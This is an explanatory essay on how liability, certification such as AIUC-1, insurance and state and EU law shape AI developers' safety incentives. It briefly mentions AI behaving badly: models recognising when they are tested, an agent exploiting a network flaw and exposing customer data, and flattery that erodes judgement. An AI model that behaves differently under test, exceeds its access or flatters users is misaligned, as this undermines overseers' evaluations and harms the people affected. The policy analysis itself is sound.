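
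Rival companies supported the proposal, but policymakers had mixed reactions, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

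OpenAI launched Dots on the same day. Sam Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

In November Amodei went further and outlined legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a complete halt to development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

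According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but does not want the rules set by the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

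A slowdown that affects all developers equally favours the leader. If a rival is three months behind and everyone then works at half speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's present level. But a rule that slows only some developers helps the others catch up. The proposed wait is designed to protect Anthropic's lead, yet it could erase much of it, because American law would not bind Moonshot, which is only about three months behind.

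Amodei's change of mind about slowing AI development could reflect either Anthropic's competitive position or the progress of the models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic, and supports slowing down now that Anthropic leads. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so researchers could not have used the extra time well.

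Self-interest also does not rule out a race to the bottom. In the racing models, every developer would be better off if all slowed down, and Bueno de Mesquita expects firms to support regulation for that reason. A developer trapped in a race would therefore ask for similar rules to one trying to entrench its lead. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, which is slightly better evidence of a race, since trailing companies have less to gain from preserving the current order. However, all of them could benefit from rules that make it harder for new companies to enter.

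A developer's voluntary sacrifices are more informative. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and no law held back its rivals, so the pause is hard to explain as regulatory capture alone.

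A company still gives up less by pausing releases than by pausing development, because it can keep using its unreleased models to build their successors. Pausing releases is also easier for a company that is ahead. The pause would be harder to maintain if a rival released a stronger model with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic's February policy did not promise to wait in that situation.

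## How liability, testing and standards change what competition rewards

A developer that promises caution can change its mind when a rival pulls ahead. Laws, insurers and outside testers can make caution profitable even if nobody believes the promise. They can make carelessness expensive by having developers pay for the harm their agents cause, or they can help careful developers win more sales by showing buyers which developers are careful.

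### How much of the harm a developer should pay for

It seems natural to make a developer pay for all the harm its product does. Choi and colleagues show that this can make a monopolist too cautious. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, so a fully liable developer weighs all of the harm against only part of the benefit. Its decision matches society's interest if

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*.

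Here *D* is the total harm if the product turns out to be unsafe and *L* is the part the developer pays. If the product is safe, *B* is the developer's profit and *C* is what customers gain beyond the price.

Suppose profit is 2, the customers' gain is 4 and the harm is 90. The condition becomes (90 − *L*)/*L* = 2, so the right liability is 30. The developer receives a third of the benefit and should therefore pay a third of the harm. Society gains from a release if the chance that the product is unsafe is below 6/96, or 6.25%. The developer gains if that chance is below 2/(2 + *L*), which is also 6.25% when *L* is 30.

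| Liability | Developer releases if the risk is below | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | Releases some products that do more harm than good |
| 30 | 6.25% | Releases the right products |
| 90 | 2.2% | Withholds some useful products |

Under the right liability rule, somebody else still bears 60 of the 90. The rule makes the developer's decision efficient, but it doesn't compensate the victims.

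Liability must also correct for competition, because part of what a developer gains by releasing early is customers taken from a rival, and society gains nothing when customers change sellers. In the earlier example of two firms with identical risks, both released early when an early release kept 80% of the market, though both would have been better off waiting. Liability in that example equalled the profit from a safe product, and by the model's formulas it would have to be about 31% higher before both firms were sure to wait.

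That increase does no harm in the example because the tests catch every unsafe product. If tests miss some, higher liability also discourages worthwhile releases. Choi and colleagues would rather weaken the race through public support for open-weight models and wider access to computing power and data. They accept that governments may have little control over first-mover advantages, and that in that case direct rules on release may be necessary.

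A company also can't pay more in liability than it has. A startup with assets of 5 that faces a liability of 30 can lose only 5, so in the example above it would release at any risk below 29%.

### Rules for deployers and rules for providers

A regulator also has to decide which company in the chain to regulate. Tsoy compares several interventions in the model described earlier, where one provider supplies an AI model to competing deployers.

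A regulator could set a minimum safety level for the finished product. If the minimum is below what deployers already aim for, nothing changes. If it is higher, deployers make up the difference, and the provider invests at least as much as before. But a very strict minimum can lead deployers not to use the model at all.

Auditing the provider's model can have little effect on the safety of the finished agents, because deployers can respond by doing less safety work themselves. Suppose each deployer aims for a total safety level of 100, the provider's training supplies 30 and the deployer adds 70. If the regulator makes the provider supply 50, each deployer adds only 50, and the agents are as safe as before. The audit only saves the deployers from each duplicating the same 20 units of work. To make the agents safer, the regulator would have to require more than 100 from the provider, which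 could drive it out of the market.

Fines and subsidies give deployers a financial reason to make their systems safer. If accidents are inversely proportional to safety training, doubling the cost of accidents to a deployer raises its safety target by 41% and cuts accidents by 29%. Halving the price of safety training has the same effect. Fines reduce companies' profits and may slow adoption, while subsidies use public money. A subsidy must also go to the right company, because a small subsidy to deployers achieves nothing if the provider already supplies so much safety that deployers add none.

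Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. That matters a great deal for agents, since models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

### Certificates for agents

Certification addresses the lemons problem by giving careful sellers a way to prove that they are careful. The most prominent certificate for agents in late 2026 was AIUC-1, which the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, covering matters such as sandboxes, human oversight and password handling. Outside testers must attack the agent every quarter.

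Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process from the viewpoint of the first auditing firm AIUC approved. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's safeguards and helps close them. It then tests the agent for false statements, prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, the auditor judges all the evidence. This usually takes four to eight weeks.

Certification was spreading quickly among businesses. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain an insurance policy backed by the AIUC-1 certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Lovable was the first certified platform for coding agents. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, added the certificate to a registry that corporate buyers can search. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that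 in October AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA already governs SOC 2 audits.

InsurTech Insights reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Even if an agent resisted 5,000 independent attacks, a buyer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.06% of such attacks would succeed. An agent that faced 10,000 similar attacks a month might still fail six times. That limit is useful for a customer-service agent but too high for an agent that can empty a bank account.

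The accounting firm KPMG had one of its internal agents certified, but one of its executives told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

### Who pays the tester

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. Auditors compete for repeat business, so they have a reason to be quick and lenient. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps companies prepare, so it tests fixes it helped to make.

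Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and inflated ratings followed. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. This is a serious difference from the rating agencies, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, and it applies only to failures that lead to a claim.

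A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A fund that all developers pay into could similarly improve audits of agents, although a model's conduct is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

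### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance can turn a hidden error rate into a visible price. If each error costs the buyer $1,000, full insurance at cost would add $5.00 a task for agent A in the first worked example and 50 cents for agent B. The buyer could then see that A is worth $4.50 a task and B $8.50, without knowing anything about their errors.

If the insurer can't tell the agents apart either, it might charge the average, $2.75, for both. A is then worth $6.75 a task to the buyer and B is worth $6.25, so the buyer chooses A, the careless agent, and the insurer pays for A's mistakes. Insurance therefore rewards trustworthiness only if riskier agents cost more to insure.

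In Fortune (2025), AIUC's founder Kvist points to electrical appliances and cars as precedents, where insurers helped create safety tests. Those insurers could count fires and crashes, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have few past claims from which to price agents. They also struggle to decide what counts as an attack. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits a flaw and exposes customers' data. The company suffers a loss, but there was no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

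Insurance cover for AI failures in 2026 depended heavily on the type of policy. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sold cover for specific failures such as false statements and poor performance. In September, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Claims Journal found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies applied to AI rather than excluding it. Some in the industry were discussing exclusions for losses that occur when one model's failure affects many companies at once, or when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

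Insurers that sell general liability cover, which pays when a business injures outsiders or damages their property, were moving the other way. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude such harm when it arises from generative AI, and reports that more insurers were seeking state regulators' permission to use them. An exclusion gives a wealthy company more reason to be careful, because it must pay for the harm itself, but the victim gets nothing if the company can't pay.

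Many buyers may not know whether their insurance covers AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, said that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Kenneally and the head of Marsh both have something to sell, but the problem they describe is plausible because most policies don't mention AI.

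### What happened when restaurants had to show their grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for scores of at least 90 out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. Restaurants with an A gained about 5.7% in revenue, while those with a C lost about 1%. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, and customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall. The study became a standard example of how disclosure can make sellers improve.

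The health result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in Southern California's history had struck just before the cards were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Ho had already shown in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which made the grade almost useless to a diner choosing between them.

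The cards are therefore good evidence that sellers respond to published grades, but weak evidence that customers end up safer. Anyone who publishes safety grades for agents should expect the grades to rise, and will need to count actual harm separately to know whether the agents have improved.

### Proving who sent an agent and what it may buy

A victim can't complain about an agent without knowing whose it is. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets websites check which company runs an agent. The company publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website uses the public key to verify the signature. In October 2025 Visa introduced a related system, the Trusted Agent Protocol, to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors.

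Payment standards add proof of what the customer authorised. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a customer can sign an instruction such as "buy running shoes for up to $120". Signed records link that instruction to the basket and the payment. If the agent buys a $400 pair, the records can help show whether the customer, the agent or the shop was at fault.

Under the earlier formula, a $10,000 failure costs the developer only $1,250 when the buyer's share of the harm, the chance of discovery and the chance of correct blame are all one half. If signatures raise the chance of correct blame to 0.9, the developer's cost rises to $2,250. A lasting identity also makes it harder for a cheating agent to return under a new name.

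A signature shows who sent an agent but not whether it behaves well, and the owner of a disguised agent can leave the signature off. If most honest agents sign, however, websites can be more suspicious of unsigned ones. Large websites could also misuse signatures to admit their own agents and turn away a competitor's, so an identity standard may need a rule on fair access.

Governments have mostly offered voluntary standards and guidance so far. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a programme on agent standards in early 2026. In January 2026 Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before using it, require human approval for important or irreversible actions, and monitor the agent afterwards. Such guidance gives smaller buyers questions to ask about safety properties they might otherwise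 overlook, but buyers face no penalty for ignoring it.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest AI law but has postponed much of it. The AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively. A company that prepared for the original dates has already spent the money, while a slower rival can delay the expense, so the postponement weakens the reward for preparing early.

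A revised EU directive on product liability may affect developers sooner. It is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that a defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence or have bought the product, so sellers can be liable for some harm to third parties. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a business whose website an agent overloaded. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

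Courts can also apply older law to deployers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was under 1,000 Canadian dollars, but a deployer that can't blame its software has a reason to buy software that makes fewer mistakes.

In the United States, the main laws on developers of advanced AI come from the states. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Fines are up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the fine matters less than the publicity.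 The law concentrates on catastrophic harm and doesn't cover most of the harm an office agent might do to a stranger. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which makes their future less certain.

Neither California nor New York requires regular audits by outsiders. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required them, but the governor vetoed it. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored that state's law, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in other states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.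 Amodei's legislative plan would make outside testing compulsory nationwide, but Congress has not adopted it.

### Whether users' trust keeps regulators strict

Regulators and certifiers respond to incentives too. *Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who gradually copy whichever behaviour benefits them most. The numbers below come from a later version of the model.

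When users adopt an AI system, the developer and the regulator each earn 4. The regulator gains because adoption brings taxes or funding. Safe development costs the developer 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5. Monitoring costs the regulator 0.5.

If users trust AI whatever the regulator does, then when the developer is safe, the regulator's payoff is 4 if it is lenient and 3.5 if it is strict. The regulator therefore becomes lenient, and the developer then gets 4 by cutting corners and 3.5 by being safe. The government could reward the regulator for each violation it catches, but once developers comply, there are no violations to catch, and the regulator again has a reason to be lenient.

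If users adopt AI only when they know the regulator is strict, a strict regulator earns 3.5 and a lenient one earns nothing, so the regulator stays strict and the developer keeps building safe systems. This works only if monitoring is affordable. If monitoring costs 5, a strict regulator loses 1 even when everyone trusts it, and regulation collapses.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play users, developers and regulators. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conditional trust made users more trusting and the other players more careful. The theory predicts this when the monitoring cost is low, but it also happened when the cost was 5 and a strict regulator was bound to lose. With Mistral Large, conditional trust led to distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation even when the monitoring cost was low, while unconditional trust went with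 good conduct. The results changed again when the models played ten rounds. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while with Mistral Large cooperation dipped and then recovered.

Neither model consistently followed the payoffs, so the experiment is better evidence about these two models, both now old, than about regulation. Buscemi and colleagues suspect that the models partly repeated attitudes from their training data. The original theory is more useful and also applies to private certifiers. If buyers accept any certificate without asking how strict the tests were, certifiers have no reason to make the tests strict.

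### Objections to rules and certificates

A common objection is that rules protect large companies. Compliance that costs $2 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but a negligible share of Anthropic's. Europe's privacy law provides some evidence for this objection. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after enforcement began. They tended to drop the smaller ones, which made that market 17% more concentrated. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

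A revenue threshold such as California's spares startups most of the burden, and certification can even help them. In the earlier reputation example, a careful newcomer lost 4 per period for about ten periods before buyers recognised its quality. Those losses total about 40, so a credible certificate that cost less would have been a cheaper way to show its quality. The early customers for AIUC-1 included young companies such as Lovable and ElevenLabs, which fits this argument, although ElevenLabs was already worth $11 billion.

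Critics also worry that certifiers will test what is easy to measure and that developers will neglect the rest. Zeltser notes that companies can meet requirements in some of AIUC-1's areas, including safety and harm to society, with documents alone, and the restaurant grades are another reason for concern. Liability best answers this objection, because victims can claim compensation for failures that no test anticipated. Certification and liability can each address failures the other misses, but neither does much about harm that is both hard to measure and hard to trace, such as flattery that slowly worsens someone's judgement.

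The last objection is that strict rules will send buyers to models outside the rules, such as a foreign developer's model or a free download. Tsoy's model partly supports this, because overly strict standards can make regulated models unprofitable to use. A government can respond by holding deployers liable whichever model they choose. Suppose an unregulated model saves a business 50 cents a task but causes one extra $2,000 error in every 1,000 tasks, or $2 of harm per task. The business loses by switching if it has to pay for more than a quarter of that harm. Deployer liability works for a travel agency with a licence and a bank account, but much less well for an anonymous person who runs a downloaded agent at home, because the victim may never discover whom to sue.
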